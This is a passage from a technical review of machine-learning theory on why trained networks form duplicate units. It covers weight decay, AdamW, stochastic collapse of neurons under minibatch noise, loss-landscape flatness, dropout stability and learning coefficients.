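Weight decay can also favour computing the same answer in several different ways. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, studied networks that add two numbers modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Modulo 71, for example, 50 + 30 = 9. A network can find the answer to a + b by giving each candidate c the score

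cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Any single frequency k from 1 to (p − 1)/2 is enough to give the correct answer the highest score. For p = 71, there are 35 such frequencies.

Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. With k = 1, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.996 and the correct one scores 1, a gap of 0.004. Averaged over all 35 frequencies, the correct answer scores 1 and every wrong answer scores −0.014, so the gap grows to 1.014. Removing one frequency would leave all the answers correct, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy might call it redundant, even though every frequency helps to widen the gap.

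The margin is the smallest value of this gap over all examples. A network can increase its margin just by enlarging its weights, so it is more useful to compare networks whose weights have the same total size. As the penalty on the weights becomes very small, the margin of the network with the lowest total loss approaches the largest possible for weights of its size. Morwani and colleagues proved that in a wide enough network with squared activations, the solution with the largest margin uses every frequency, and each unit uses only one. Networks they trained with gradient descent and the matching penalty came close to this solution.

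The matching penalty that Morwani and colleagues used was the cube of each unit's total size, not ordinary weight decay. A unit with a squared activation multiplies three weights together, counting the incoming weight twice, so it resembles a path with L = 3. Ordinary decay would increase if such a unit were split into smaller copies with the same combined output, but the cubed penalty would stay the same. They also trained a ReLU network with the ordinary squared penalty, which stays the same when a ReLU unit is split. Its units concentrated about 90% of their strength in one frequency. But the proof does not cover this network, so it doesn't establish that ordinary weight decay leads to the use of all frequencies.

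### Lower rank in attention layers

Weight decay also makes attention matrices simpler. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in a two-layer linear network with enough hidden units, weight decay of strength λ reduces a feature's strength from σ in the data to σ − λ, and removes the feature if σ is below λ. With two layers, however, it doesn't prevent several units from sharing a strong feature.

Removing features can make a layer more redundant without creating copies. If a layer of 100 units represents 60 features and weight decay removes the 20 weakest, the number of linearly redundant units rises from 40 to 60.

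Kobayashi and colleagues tested the effect in practice by training language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, using different amounts of weight decay in the attention layers. (These models used some dropout on the input vectors.) They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to account for 95% of their sum. More decay produced lower ranks in both the query-key and the value-output products.

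A decay of 0.1 in the attention layers gave the best predictions and 0.25 gave slightly worse ones, so strong decay probably removed some useful directions. The researchers also found that the query and key matrices in Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, were closely balanced, as one would expect if weight decay had affected its training.

Weight decay may reduce rank only slightly at common settings. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also found that rank fell steadily as decay increased, but the matrices were still close to full rank at the default setting of 0.1. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product.

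The calculation for a duplicated head predicts that stronger decay should leave fewer copies of the same attention pattern, but neither study compared heads with one another to test this. Both measured rank within each head, and two identical heads can each have a low rank.

### What changes with AdamW

The calculations so far assume plain gradient descent, but language models usually train with an optimizer called AdamW. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, and applies weight decay separately:

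new weight = old weight − η × (average gradient / (typical size + ε) + λ × old weight).

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, AdamW's weight decay is no longer equivalent to adding a squared penalty on the weights to the loss.

*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) describes the optimizer as tending to minimize the loss subject to a limit on the largest weight. Kobayashi and colleagues calculate that if training converges, every weight must be smaller than 1/λ, or 10 for a decay of 0.1. Copies reduce the largest weight at every depth L. Using two equal paths instead of one lowers it from 1 to 0.5 for L = 1, to 0.71 for L = 2 and to 0.79 for L = 3. But the weights of 1 in a single path are already well below the limit of 10, so the limit alone does not favour splitting it.

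Kobayashi and colleagues also show that for weights far below the limit, AdamW can settle at the same points as gradient descent with a squared penalty of strength about ε × λ, which is only 0.000000001 with their settings. In practice the penalty is much stronger, because minibatch noise keeps the typical size of the gradient far above ε. The strength then varies from weight to weight, so the exact neutrality of the two-weight case may not hold. But in their experiments with AdamW, decay still balanced the matrices and lowered their rank, so the results for L = 2 seem to be a reasonable guide.

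AdamW's division of each gradient by its typical size may also protect components that are rarely useful. Suppose a weight of 0.05 has a helpful gradient of size 1 on one step in a thousand and zero on the rest, and that λ is 0.1. Decay pulls on the weight with strength 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Under plain gradient descent the helpful push averages only 0.001, so the weight shrinks. If AdamW estimates the typical size over many thousands of steps, it divides the gradient by about 0.03. This raises the average push from 0.001 to about 0.03, and the weight grows. If the estimate covers only about the last 20 steps, as in Kobayashi and colleagues' language models, the push averages about 0.006, barely enough to outweigh the decay. A backup head that is useful on only a few texts could therefore survive under AdamW when the same decay setting would erase it under plain gradient descent.

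## Minibatch noise and neurons that become identical

Weight decay makes two similar units more alike when the difference between them does little to lower the loss. Minibatch noise may have the same effect, although one would expect random disturbances to push units apart. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, argue that this noise can produce whole groups of neurons with nearly the same weights. (A neuron here means a unit together with its incoming and outgoing weights.)

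### Why identical neurons stay identical

In the earlier analysis of ReLU units, each training step added η × a × d to a unit's incoming weights, where a is its outgoing weight and d depends on the examples that activate it. Two neurons with the same incoming and outgoing weights are active on the same examples, so they have the same d and receive the same update. This holds for every minibatch, so the neurons stay identical. The parameter values that make the two neurons identical form what Chen and colleagues call an invariant set, which stochastic gradient descent (SGD) never leaves once inside, whatever the learning rate or batch size.

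Two neurons with identical incoming weights and activations will still separate if their outgoing weights differ, unless the slopes of their activation functions are zero. Each neuron's gradient is scaled by its outgoing weight. If the outgoing weights are 0.3 and 0.7, and the learning rate times the rest of the gradient is 0.1 in some direction, the incoming weights move by 0.03 and 0.07 in that direction.

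Joudaki and colleagues proved that clones persist as long as certain sums of weights are equal, even if the individual outgoing weights differ. Suppose two clones with activation u feed two units in the next layer. One unit receives them through weights of 3 and 1, and the other through weights of 1 and 3. Both units receive 4u, so they are clones too. If these two units have equal outgoing weights, all four connecting weights get the same gradient, and both pairs remain clones. A researcher who looks for clones by comparing weights would miss these clones.

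A layer of 512 neurons contains 130,816 pairs, and each pair has an invariant set where its two neurons are identical. Each neuron also has an invariant set where all its weights are zero, provided that its activation function gives zero for an input of zero. Random initial weights lie outside all of these sets, so neurons will become identical only if something in training moves the weights towards one of these sets.

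### How noise can close a gap

Since identical neurons get identical updates, nearly identical neurons get nearly identical ones. For a small gap between two neurons, each minibatch multiplies the gap by some factor:

new gap = (1 − η × c) × old gap.

Here c is the curvature of that minibatch's loss in the direction that separates the neurons. It is positive if separating them raises that loss and negative if it lowers it.

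Suppose c is 9 on half of the minibatches and −11 on the other half, so the average is −1. The network would do better overall if the neurons differed. Gradient descent on the full training set multiplies the gap by 1 + η at every step, so the neurons move apart at any learning rate.

With minibatches and a learning rate of 0.05, each step multiplies the gap between the two neurons by either 0.55 or 1.55. These factors still average 1.05, but one step of each kind multiplies the gap by 0.55 × 1.55 ≈ 0.85. A typical run of 100 steps has about 50 of each kind, which shrink the gap to about 0.0003 of its original size and make the neurons almost identical. The average gap over many runs grows by a factor of about 130, but only because a few runs happen to draw far more minibatches with the factor 1.55.

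The general rule follows from taking logarithms, which turn the products into sums. If a step changes the gap by a fraction r, its logarithm changes by

ln(1 + r) ≈ r − r²/2.

The first term averages to the ordinary growth rate. The second is negative whether the gap grew or shrank, so noise always lowers the logarithm's average change. In the example, the average of r is 0.05 and the average of r² is about 0.25, which gives a drift of about −0.08 per step.

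Chen and colleagues use a continuous version of this process called geometric Brownian motion, in which a quantity θ changes by

dθ = μ × θ × dt + ζ × θ × dB.

The first term is steady growth at rate μ. In the second, dB is a small random disturbance and ζ sets its strength. Both terms are proportional to θ. Over a short time dt, r averages μ dt and r² averages ζ² dt, so the logarithm of θ drifts at a rate of

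μ − ζ²/2.

If ζ² is greater than 2μ, the drift is negative and θ goes to zero, even though it would grow without the noise.

### A minimum that training leaves

Geometric Brownian motion can grow forever, but a network's weights usually settle near a minimum of the loss. Chen and colleagues therefore add noise to a loss with two minima,

loss = ¼ × (θ² − μ)².

For μ = 1, the loss is zero at θ = 1 and θ = −1, and it rises to 0.25 between them at θ = 0. Gradient descent started anywhere except θ = 0 moves to one of the two minima.

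With noise of size ζ × θ, θ behaves almost the same near the hump as before, because the slope there is close to −μθ. Collapse therefore begins at ζ² = 2μ, or ζ ≈ 1.41 for μ = 1. When ζ is larger than this, θ ends up at the top of the hump, where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby. Noise of a constant size would not have this effect, because it would keep pushing θ off the top.

Chen and colleagues simulated the process with μ = 1.5, for which the threshold noise level ζ is about 1.73. At ζ = 0.1, the runs stayed near the two minima at about ±1.22. At ζ = 1 they spread out and shifted towards zero, and at ζ = 2.5 they collapsed to zero. Across 50 noise levels between 0 and 3, the change was abrupt and came where the formula predicts.

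For a pair of neurons, θ corresponds to the gap between them. Noise can therefore keep two neurons identical even when the loss would be lower if they differed. The condition for collapse is exact in this one-dimensional case. For many weights at once, Chen and colleagues proved only that a stricter condition is sufficient, and only for a continuous approximation to SGD.

### Learning rate, batch size and weight decay in one condition

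*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* derives a similar condition directly from the individual steps of SGD. The gap closes if the average of ln|1 − η × (c + γ)| is negative, where γ is the curvature that weight decay adds to each minibatch's loss.

In the example with curvatures of 9 and −11, the gap grows at a learning rate of 0.005, since 0.955 × 1.055 is slightly more than 1. It starts to close once the learning rate exceeds about 0.02. Larger batches make the gap less likely to close because they average out the differences in curvature. At a learning rate of 0.05, the gap would grow if the batches were four times as large.

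Weight decay makes collapse easier. If γ is 0.5, the average curvature rises from −1 to −0.5, and the critical learning rate falls from about 0.02 to about 0.01. If γ is greater than 1, the average curvature is positive and small steps close the gap even without noise. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) also describes weight decay and strong gradient noise as alternative causes of collapse, and proposes a way to remove the symmetries that make collapse possible. Removing them would test whether symmetry is responsible for clones, but it could not separate noise from weight decay because it would block both causes.

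Noise can also leave the ratio between copies unchanged. In the parallel-path model with two weights per path, suppose both weights are 0.8 in one path and 0.6 in the other, so the paths contribute 0.64 and 0.36. If random label errors make the output seem too high by 0.5 on some step, a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies all four weights by 0.95. Every other step also multiplies them by a common factor, so the ratio between the paths never changes. Noise can merge two neurons only if it affects the difference between them separately from their overall size, which can happen when the neurons respond to different inputs.

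### Identical neurons in image classifiers

To look for collapse in full-sized networks, Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. VGG-16 is a conventional image network without residual connections, and they trained it without dropout. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function, because ReLU has a scaling symmetry that may create further invariant sets. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged.

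After training, several layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly the same weights. The researchers sorted the neurons by their incoming weights alone and found that neurons in the same cluster also had similar outgoing weights. The theory predicts this, and it is stronger evidence than similar activations would be. In the layers with strong collapse, a group of very similar pairs of neurons emerged during training, while in other layers most pairs remained unrelated.

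They counted two neurons as identical if the distance between them was below 10% on a scale relative to the size of their weights. The formula in the paper uses squared distances:

distance = 2 × |wᵢ − wⱼ|² / (|wᵢ|² + |wⱼ|²).

Two unrelated neurons have a distance of about 2. For two weight vectors of equal length, a distance of 0.1 means they point within about 18 degrees of each other and differ by about 32% of their length. These neurons are only nearly identical, but two random vectors with hundreds or thousands of weights would practically never be this close.

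Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons after 100,000 steps. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons dropped sharply where layer width doubles from 256 to 512 channels, which suggests that collapse removed some of the extra capacity.

Longer training had a similar effect. At a learning rate of 0.1, the training loss and the accuracy on new images levelled off by 10,000 steps, but the number of independent neurons kept falling when training continued at that rate to 20,000 and 40,000 steps. Networks that spent longer at 0.1 were also more accurate after the researchers lowered the rate to 0.01.

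However, a lower count of independent neurons can mean that more neurons merged, that more shrank towards zero, or both. This is because the researchers excluded "vanishing" neurons, whose incoming and outgoing weights were both small compared with the largest in the layer, before grouping the rest. So although the clusters show that near-copies exist, the trends with learning rate and training time can't tell us how many more of them formed.

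### The batch size problem

When Chen and colleagues varied the batch size at a fixed learning rate of 0.02, the number of independent neurons changed in complicated ways that differed between layers. If minibatch noise causes the collapse, halving the batch size should instead have had roughly the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may come from random alterations to the training images, or from how they drew minibatches, since their theory assumes that each draw is independent of the last. In a linear network that they also trained, smaller batches had the effect the theory predicts.

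Weight decay may explain part of the mismatch. All the training used momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005, according to the appendix. How much decay shrinks the weights depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, but not on the batch size. At a learning rate of 0.1, with the usual form of momentum, decay takes about 1,400 steps to halve any weight that the gradient does not maintain. Over 100,000 steps, it would halve an unneeded difference between two neurons about 72 times, compared with about 7 times at a learning rate of 0.01. At the 0.1 rate, it would halve the difference about 7 times by step 10,000 and 29 times by step 40,000.

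Weight decay would therefore leave fewer independent neurons at higher learning rates and after longer training, even if minibatch noise had no effect. This seriously weakens the evidence, because redundancy in the networks that Doimo and colleagues studied depended on weight decay.

An experiment with label noise gives better evidence that noise has an effect. Chen and colleagues gave a random share of the training images wrong labels, drawing them afresh for each minibatch. With the learning rate, weight decay and number of steps held fixed, more label noise left fewer independent neurons. But wrong labels also change the average loss, since they weaken the link between images and classes, so the number of independent neurons may have fallen partly because there was less to learn.

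Chen and colleagues also trained a network with two neurons on randomly generated inputs with label noise, and the neurons became identical. This happened faster as the learning rate or the noise increased, but above a certain level of either, it no longer happened. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism in a very small network. Testing it in VGG-16 would mean varying the batch size with weight decay switched off, which they did not do.

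### A simpler network of the same width

In this account, duplicate neurons are a sign that the network has become simpler. The architecture fixes the number of neurons in a layer, so the layer can lose distinct features only if some neurons become inactive or duplicate others. If 512 neurons merge into 200 groups of identical neurons, the layer can compute only what a layer of 200 neurons could.

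Collapse merges neurons when the training data give too weak or inconsistent a signal to keep them apart, whereas insurance against damage would duplicate the most useful features. Clones may still make the layer more robust, because if ten of them share a feature equally, removing one loses only a tenth of it. Gradient noise produces this robustness even though no neurons are removed during training.

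Chen and colleagues use a two-layer linear network to explain why such simplification might improve accuracy on new data. The network learns from a simpler teacher network whose outputs contain random errors. Under their assumptions, each direction in the data behaves like a separate double well. If a direction's strength is below η × ζ²/2, noise keeps the network's weight on it at zero, so the network never learns it.

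Suppose the threshold, η × ζ²/2, is 0.2. A direction of strength 0.1, which may come only from errors in the training data, then collapses, while one of strength 1 survives. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its value reduces the threshold to 0.02, so the weak direction can start to grow. But it starts so close to zero that training can end before the network learns the errors. A longer period at the high rate delays this growth further.

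In this model, it is hard to tell from the finished network whether noise or weight decay simplified it. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the average strength of each direction evolves as if weight decay of strength η × ζ²/2 had replaced the noise. When η × ζ²/2 is 0.2, a direction of strength 1 would shrink to 0.8 on average, as Kobayashi and colleagues derived for weight decay of 0.2. The noise also evens out the weights of the two layers, as weight decay does.

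### Noise that separates clones

Noise pulls neurons towards becoming identical only if it stops changing the difference between them once they are identical. Minibatch noise meets this condition because both neurons process the same examples. Label noise does too, even though it is explicit noise, because a wrong label affects both neurons equally. Dropout noise does not, because it acts on each neuron separately.

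| Source of randomness | Same for two clones in one layer? | What happens to exact clones |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of minibatch | Yes | They stay identical |
| Noise on labels | Yes | They stay identical |
| Skipping a whole layer | Yes | They stay identical |
| Dropout of single units | No | They can separate |
| Independent noise on each gradient | No | They can separate |

The cloning experiments by Joudaki and colleagues covered several of these cases. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, doubled their width by copying every unit, and rescaled the weights so that the wider network computed the same function. They then trained it for another 500 epochs without weight decay. To check whether the copies stayed identical, they measured how much of the variation in each unit's activations was explained by the average of its group of clones. A score of 1 means the clones are identical.

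The clones stayed together under plain SGD in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and in small image transformers. Training kept the network equivalent to the original narrow one, so the extra units gave it no new abilities. Dropout at a rate of only 0.1 let the clones separate, as did gradient noise. In the fully connected networks, a single noisy step started the separation, even when the noise was only 1% as large as the gradient. The transformers also left the invariant set but stayed close to it.

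The clones did not merge again after the single noisy step, although all the later steps had ordinary minibatch noise. They should have merged if this noise had attracted them strongly enough. Joudaki and colleagues suggest that the loss often curves downwards in at least some directions away from the clones. This result does not contradict Chen and colleagues, whose condition for collapse depends on the network, the data and the learning rate, but it shows that minibatch noise does not always make clones merge. The absence of weight decay may also have mattered.

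If training pulls the clones toward each other, noise that affects them separately need not drive them far apart. For example, if training shrinks the gap between them by 10% at each step while independent noise adds a random change of typical size 0.01, the gap settles at a typical size of about 0.023. The pair would then fail a strict test for identical neurons but could still pass a looser test for near-copies.

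### Duplicates without weight decay

Joudaki and colleagues also found duplicate units that they had not created. They trained image networks on 40 tasks in a row, each with five new classes, using the optimizer Adam without weight decay. The share of duplicates increased during training, including in runs without dropout. Networks with normalization layers generally developed fewer duplicates.

In a separate experiment, a small network learned from a stream of examples with plain SGD while the task slowly changed. Duplicate neurons also appeared in this experiment, and wider networks had more of them. There were fewer duplicates when the researchers switched to a training method that regularly resets the least useful units.

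These experiments show that duplicates can form without weight decay or dropout, but not that minibatch noise causes them. The researchers did not vary the batch size, and the changing tasks may be responsible. Joudaki and colleagues suggest that training compresses the representation, as in neural collapse, until many units carry the same information. Their measure could also count some units that are not copies, because it compares activations without first subtracting their averages. Two units that are always strongly active would look alike even if their small variations were unrelated.

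### What changes with Adam

Adam, which is AdamW without the separate weight decay, usually kept clones together in the cloning experiments, as SGD did. Clones with the same history have received the same gradients, so Adam has the same running estimates for both and gives them the same step.

Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, proved this for a wide class of training rules that includes SGD and Adam. The proof requires only that swapping two neurons also swaps their updates. Dropout and independent gradient noise break this condition on each step because they affect the two neurons differently.

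Under Adam, neurons with equal weights can still separate if their gradient histories differ. Suppose two neurons have the same weights and both have a gradient of 1, but Adam's estimates of their typical gradient size are 1 and 2. The first neuron then takes a step twice as large as the second, and their weights are no longer equal. If the neurons continue to receive similar gradients, the estimates gradually become more alike, so the neurons may remain near-copies. Neurons that become identical during training are therefore more likely to separate under Adam than clones that an experimenter makes with fresh estimates.

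Adam may also change which neurons collapse. As all of a neuron's weights approach zero, its gradients shrink too, so plain SGD takes smaller steps. Adam divides the gradients by their typical size, which keeps the steps larger and could repeatedly push the neuron away from zero. Two neurons that merge at larger weights still have gradients of ordinary size, so the noise in the difference between their weights can still fade as they approach each other. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* cites earlier work in which Adam-type training also converged to symmetric solutions, so this scaling does not prevent collapse altogether.

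### Step size without noise

Yang and colleagues also proved a limit on how fast neurons can approach or separate. One step multiplies the distance between two neurons by a factor between 1 − ηK and 1 + ηK, where η is the learning rate. The constant K measures how sharply the update can change when the weights change, and for gradient descent it is the largest curvature of the loss. Two different neurons can never become exactly equal if η is below 1/K, but they can merge in a single step if η is above 1/K. Neurons that are already equal stay equal at any learning rate.

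This gives large learning rates a possible effect on redundancy that doesn't require noise. Yang and colleagues suggest that training often begins with small enough steps to keep neurons distinct, then reaches regions where the curvature is too high for the step size and neurons can merge. If so, part of the learning-rate effect in VGG-16 and ResNet-18 could come from the size of the steps. (A large learning rate also favours flat regions of the loss.)

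Keeping the learning rate η below 1/K prevents two neurons from becoming exactly identical, but they can still become nearly identical. In the example with curvatures of 9 and −11, ηK is at most 0.55 in the direction that separates the neurons, yet the gap shrinks to about 0.0003 of its original size in 100 steps, so the two neurons would be the same for most practical purposes.

### Which copies in a language model this could explain

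Stochastic collapse could in principle act on the hidden units of a transformer's MLP, or on attention heads in the same layer, because swapping two of them leaves the network's function unchanged. Chen and colleagues show that the condition for collapse is stricter for units that write directly to the residual stream, because they must match in both of the layers that the residual connection joins. Hidden units inside an MLP do not have this restriction.

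Heads in different layers have no such symmetry. They read different versions of the residual stream, so even two heads with identical weights would generally receive different gradients and diverge. Stochastic collapse therefore cannot explain why a later head takes over when an earlier one is missing.

There is still little evidence from language models about copies within a layer. Chen and colleagues used convolutional image classifiers trained with SGD, and the transformers in the cloning experiments were six-layer image models. Language models use Adam-type optimizers and normalization, usually with large batches, which reduce minibatch noise. But some of the noise persists throughout their training, and without dropout, the choice of minibatches would not separate exact clones once they had formed.

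## Flat regions of the loss landscape

Training might also produce copies because networks with copies lie in flatter regions of the loss, where moving the parameters slightly does little harm. This hypothesis combines three claims: solutions with copies have lower curvature, they fill more volume in parameter space, and training prefers such solutions. It needs the last claim and at least one of the other two. (Stochastic collapse is a different mechanism, since it can end at a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions.)

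### Curvature in the parallel-path model

If the parameters move a small distance t from a minimum in a direction with curvature h, the loss rises by ½ × h × t². The largest curvature in any direction is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

In the parallel-path model the loss is ½(s − 1)², so near a perfect solution it rises only if s changes. The steepest direction is the one that changes s fastest. The curvature there is the sum of the squared slopes of s with respect to every weight, and each slope is the product of the other weights in the path. With k equal paths there are k × L weights, each of size k^(−1/L), so the top curvature is

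k × L × k^(−2(L − 1)/L) = L × k^((2 − L)/L).

| Weights in each path | One path | Two equal paths | Ten equal paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.38 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 1.26 |

Weight decay shows the opposite pattern, since its penalty falls with more copies at L = 1 and rises at L = 3. At L = 2 the top curvature equals the sum of the squared weights, so flatness and weight decay favor the same solutions, and neither favors more or fewer copies.

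The first row compares a network with one path to a network with two, but training can't change the number of paths. With two one-weight paths, both slopes are always 1, and the curvature is 2 whether or not the second path carries any signal. For deeper paths, an unused path with all its weights at zero adds no curvature. So within a fixed architecture, flatness favours copies only when L is 3 or more, and weight decay disfavours copies at those depths.

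### Rescaling the weights

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) raises a general objection to arguments from flatness. Scaling up a ReLU unit's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights to match can make the loss arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. In the model, a path with weights of 10 and 0.1 still contributes 1, but its curvature is about 100, compared with 2 when both weights are 1. A solution with copies could therefore be much sharper than one without, just because its weights are badly balanced.

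One way to deal with rescaling is to compare solutions at their flattest. The table does this by using equal weights within each path, which give the lowest curvature for a given contribution. Another is to define flatness so that rescaling doesn't affect it, as in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). However, *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) argues that rescaling individual neurons can still change the measures researchers had proposed, and calls the general problem unsolved.

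Dinh and colleagues objected that rescaling a network's weights can change flatness without changing the function it computes. They were mainly concerned with whether flatness explains accuracy on new data, which depends only on the function. Their objection matters less for where training ends up, because rescaling does change how gradient descent behaves, and the curvature with respect to the actual weights determines which solutions it can converge to.

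### Whether training prefers low curvature

Near a minimum, each step multiplies a small error in the weights by 1 − η × h, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. The gap between two neurons changed in the same way. If h is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so the weights can't settle there.

Suppose the learning rate η is 0.75, so gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below 2/η, or about 2.67. A single three-weight path has a curvature of 3, so a small error grows by a quarter at each step. With two equal paths the curvature is 2.38, and the error shrinks by about a fifth at each step. The weights can therefore settle on two equal paths but not on a single one. This fits Kim and Lee's finding that large steps spread the signal out again in deep linear networks.

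The effect is limited, though. At η = 0.75, any split more even than about 86 to 14 is stable, so nothing pushes the paths all the way to equality. At η = 0.1, the stability limit is 20, and even a solution that uses only one path is stable.

Noise can add a steadier bias towards some minima. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) cites a result by Blanc and colleagues that, near a minimum, noise tends to reduce the sum of the squared slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. At zero loss in the parallel-path model, this sum is the largest curvature of the loss. Label noise should therefore push three-weight paths towards an even split, though very slowly if one path starts near zero. It should have no effect on the split between two-weight paths.

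Minibatch noise can temporarily have the same effect. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues proved that for squared error, SGD on single examples is equivalent to full gradient descent with a particular kind of label noise, whose variance is proportional to the loss. The effect therefore fades as the network fits its data. They argue that large steps prolong it, because the weights bounce between the sides of a valley and the loss stops falling until the step size is reduced.

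One study trained an image classifier called DenseNet without weight decay and measured the share of a late layer's activations that were both distinct and nonzero, counting units with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one unit. The share was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones. A layer of 100 units would score 15% if 85 units were silent on a typical input, or if all 100 were active but formed 15 groups of near-copies. The result doesn't show which of these happened. The experiment also varied the step size rather than flatness itself, and according to the paper, researchers disagree about which measure of flatness is right.

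### Small changes and the loss of a component

Even if training does tend to find flat solutions, ablating a component could still raise the loss substantially. Curvature describes how the loss responds to tiny changes in the weights, while ablation is a large change in one particular direction.

A network with ten one-weight paths can have one solution with a weight of 1 on a single path and 0 on the rest, and another with 0.1 on every path. Both solutions have a curvature of 10, so they are equally flat, but removing the path with the largest weight raises the loss to 0.5 in the first and only 0.005 in the second.

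Extrapolating from the curvature at the solution can also overestimate the damage from removing a path. With two equal three-weight paths, it predicts a loss of 1.125 when one path's weights go to zero. The actual loss is 0.125, because the output becomes less sensitive to each weight as the weights shrink.

### Networks that survive losing half their units

A more relevant property is dropout stability. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines a network as dropout stable if removing some set of half the units in each layer and rescaling the outputs of the rest barely raises the loss. A network can be dropout stable without having been trained with dropout.

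They introduced the idea to explain mode connectivity. On a straight line between two separately trained networks the loss is usually high, but researchers had found bent paths along which it stays almost constant. Dropout stability provides a way to build such a path. With one hidden layer, it works roughly as follows:

1. Gradually shift the first network's outgoing weights onto the half of its units that can do the job alone.
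2. The other half now has no effect on the output, so change its incoming weights to those of the second network's good half.
3. Gradually move the outgoing weights from the first half to the second.
4. Restore the rest of the second network by reversing the first step.

The loss is convex in the outgoing weights, so a weighted average of two settings of these weights has a loss no higher than the larger of their two losses. If removing half the units raises each network's loss by at most ε, the loss along the path therefore exceeds the higher of the two networks' losses by at most ε.

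Kuditipudi and colleagues trained small image networks on handwritten digits without dropout and found them fairly dropout stable. This is a weak test of redundancy because they reported the best of 20 random subnetworks. A network with half its units dead would also pass, even if none of its units were copies. Extra width also doesn't guarantee that solutions are connected. For a student network of any width, they used a teacher with two hidden units to construct a task that has two perfect solutions with no low-loss path between them.

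They also proved that tolerance of noise in a network's activations can imply dropout stability, which partly links tolerance of small disturbances to tolerance of large ones. The proof requires wide layers in which no unit dominates. This condition already assumes that many units contribute to the layer's output, so the single busy path in the example above would violate it.

*Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Shevchenko and Mondelli, 2019) proves a stronger form of stability for very wide networks. Removing any set of units chosen without looking at the trained weights must barely change the loss, so a network no longer qualifies just because half its units are dead. For two-layer networks trained with small steps, the loss changes by at most about √(log M / M), where M is the number of units that remain, regardless of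 the original width.

The proof relies on scaling the output as an average over the units, so that each unit contributes very little. In a wide enough network, the trained units behave almost like independent draws from one distribution. Even if no two units are copies, half of them give nearly the same average as all of them, just as a poll of 5,000 people gives nearly the same result as a poll of 10,000.

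Shevchenko and Mondelli removed half the units from every layer of trained networks with 12,800 units per layer. Classification error rose by 0.35% in a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits and by 3.6% in a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 features that another network had already extracted. When they repeated the removal at the start of training, the change in loss shrank with width much as it did after training. Some of this robustness therefore comes from averaging over many random units rather than from training.

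Mode connectivity also gives training no reason to choose copies, because the loss is almost the same all along a connecting path.

### Which solutions fill more volume

Gradient descent may find redundant features because more parameter settings produce them than produce non-redundant ones. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which different parameter settings can produce the same function, gives a way to measure this. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) considers the volume of parameter settings near a solution that have a loss within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A lower λ means more volume remains near the solution.

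Each ordinary curved direction adds ½ to λ, because a loss of ½ × h × t² stays below ε only while t is below √(2ε/h). A perfectly flat direction adds nothing, so 2λ is the effective number of parameters. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) explains that, in the simplest cases, λ is half the number of directions that lead away from the surface of equally good solutions.

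Every perfect solution of the parallel-path model has exactly one such direction, the one that changes s, so the exponent λ is ½ whether the other paths are copies or dead. With three-weight paths, the low-loss region is about 12% thicker around an even split than around a single path, because the even split has lower curvature. Rescaling can change that thickness but not the exponent.

When units are nonlinear, a dead unit adds less to λ than a duplicate does. Suppose a spare unit has a smooth activation function and 100 incoming weights. If its outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values, and the unit adds only ½ to λ. If it is instead an equal copy of another unit, the two sets of incoming weights must stay close together. Moving them apart by v in opposite directions changes the output in proportion to v² and the loss in proportion to v⁴. Each of the 100 such directions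 adds ¼ to λ, so the copy adds 25.

*Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (2019) points out that the loss stays the same while a ReLU unit remains inactive, so a unit that is inactive on all the data adds nothing to λ. A copied ReLU unit can match this on a finite training set, because a tiny change in its weights need not alter which examples activate it, but it cannot add less to λ.

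The link between volume and training is also uncertain. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the learning coefficient comes from a Bayesian view of learning, in which every parameter setting is weighted by how well it fits the data. Gradient descent instead follows a single path from one starting point.

A small experiment suggests that gradient descent can favor solutions other than those that volume predicts. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) reports 50 student networks, each with ten hidden units, that learned to match a smaller teacher almost perfectly. Of the 500 units, 34 were silent, with an outgoing weight of zero, while 54 belonged to pairs with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights that cancelled. Two silent units add 1 to λ, and a cancelling pair with n incoming weights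 per unit adds (n + 1)/2. Since a larger λ means less volume, the pairs should be rarer whenever n is above 1 if volume alone decides.

### Training for flatness directly

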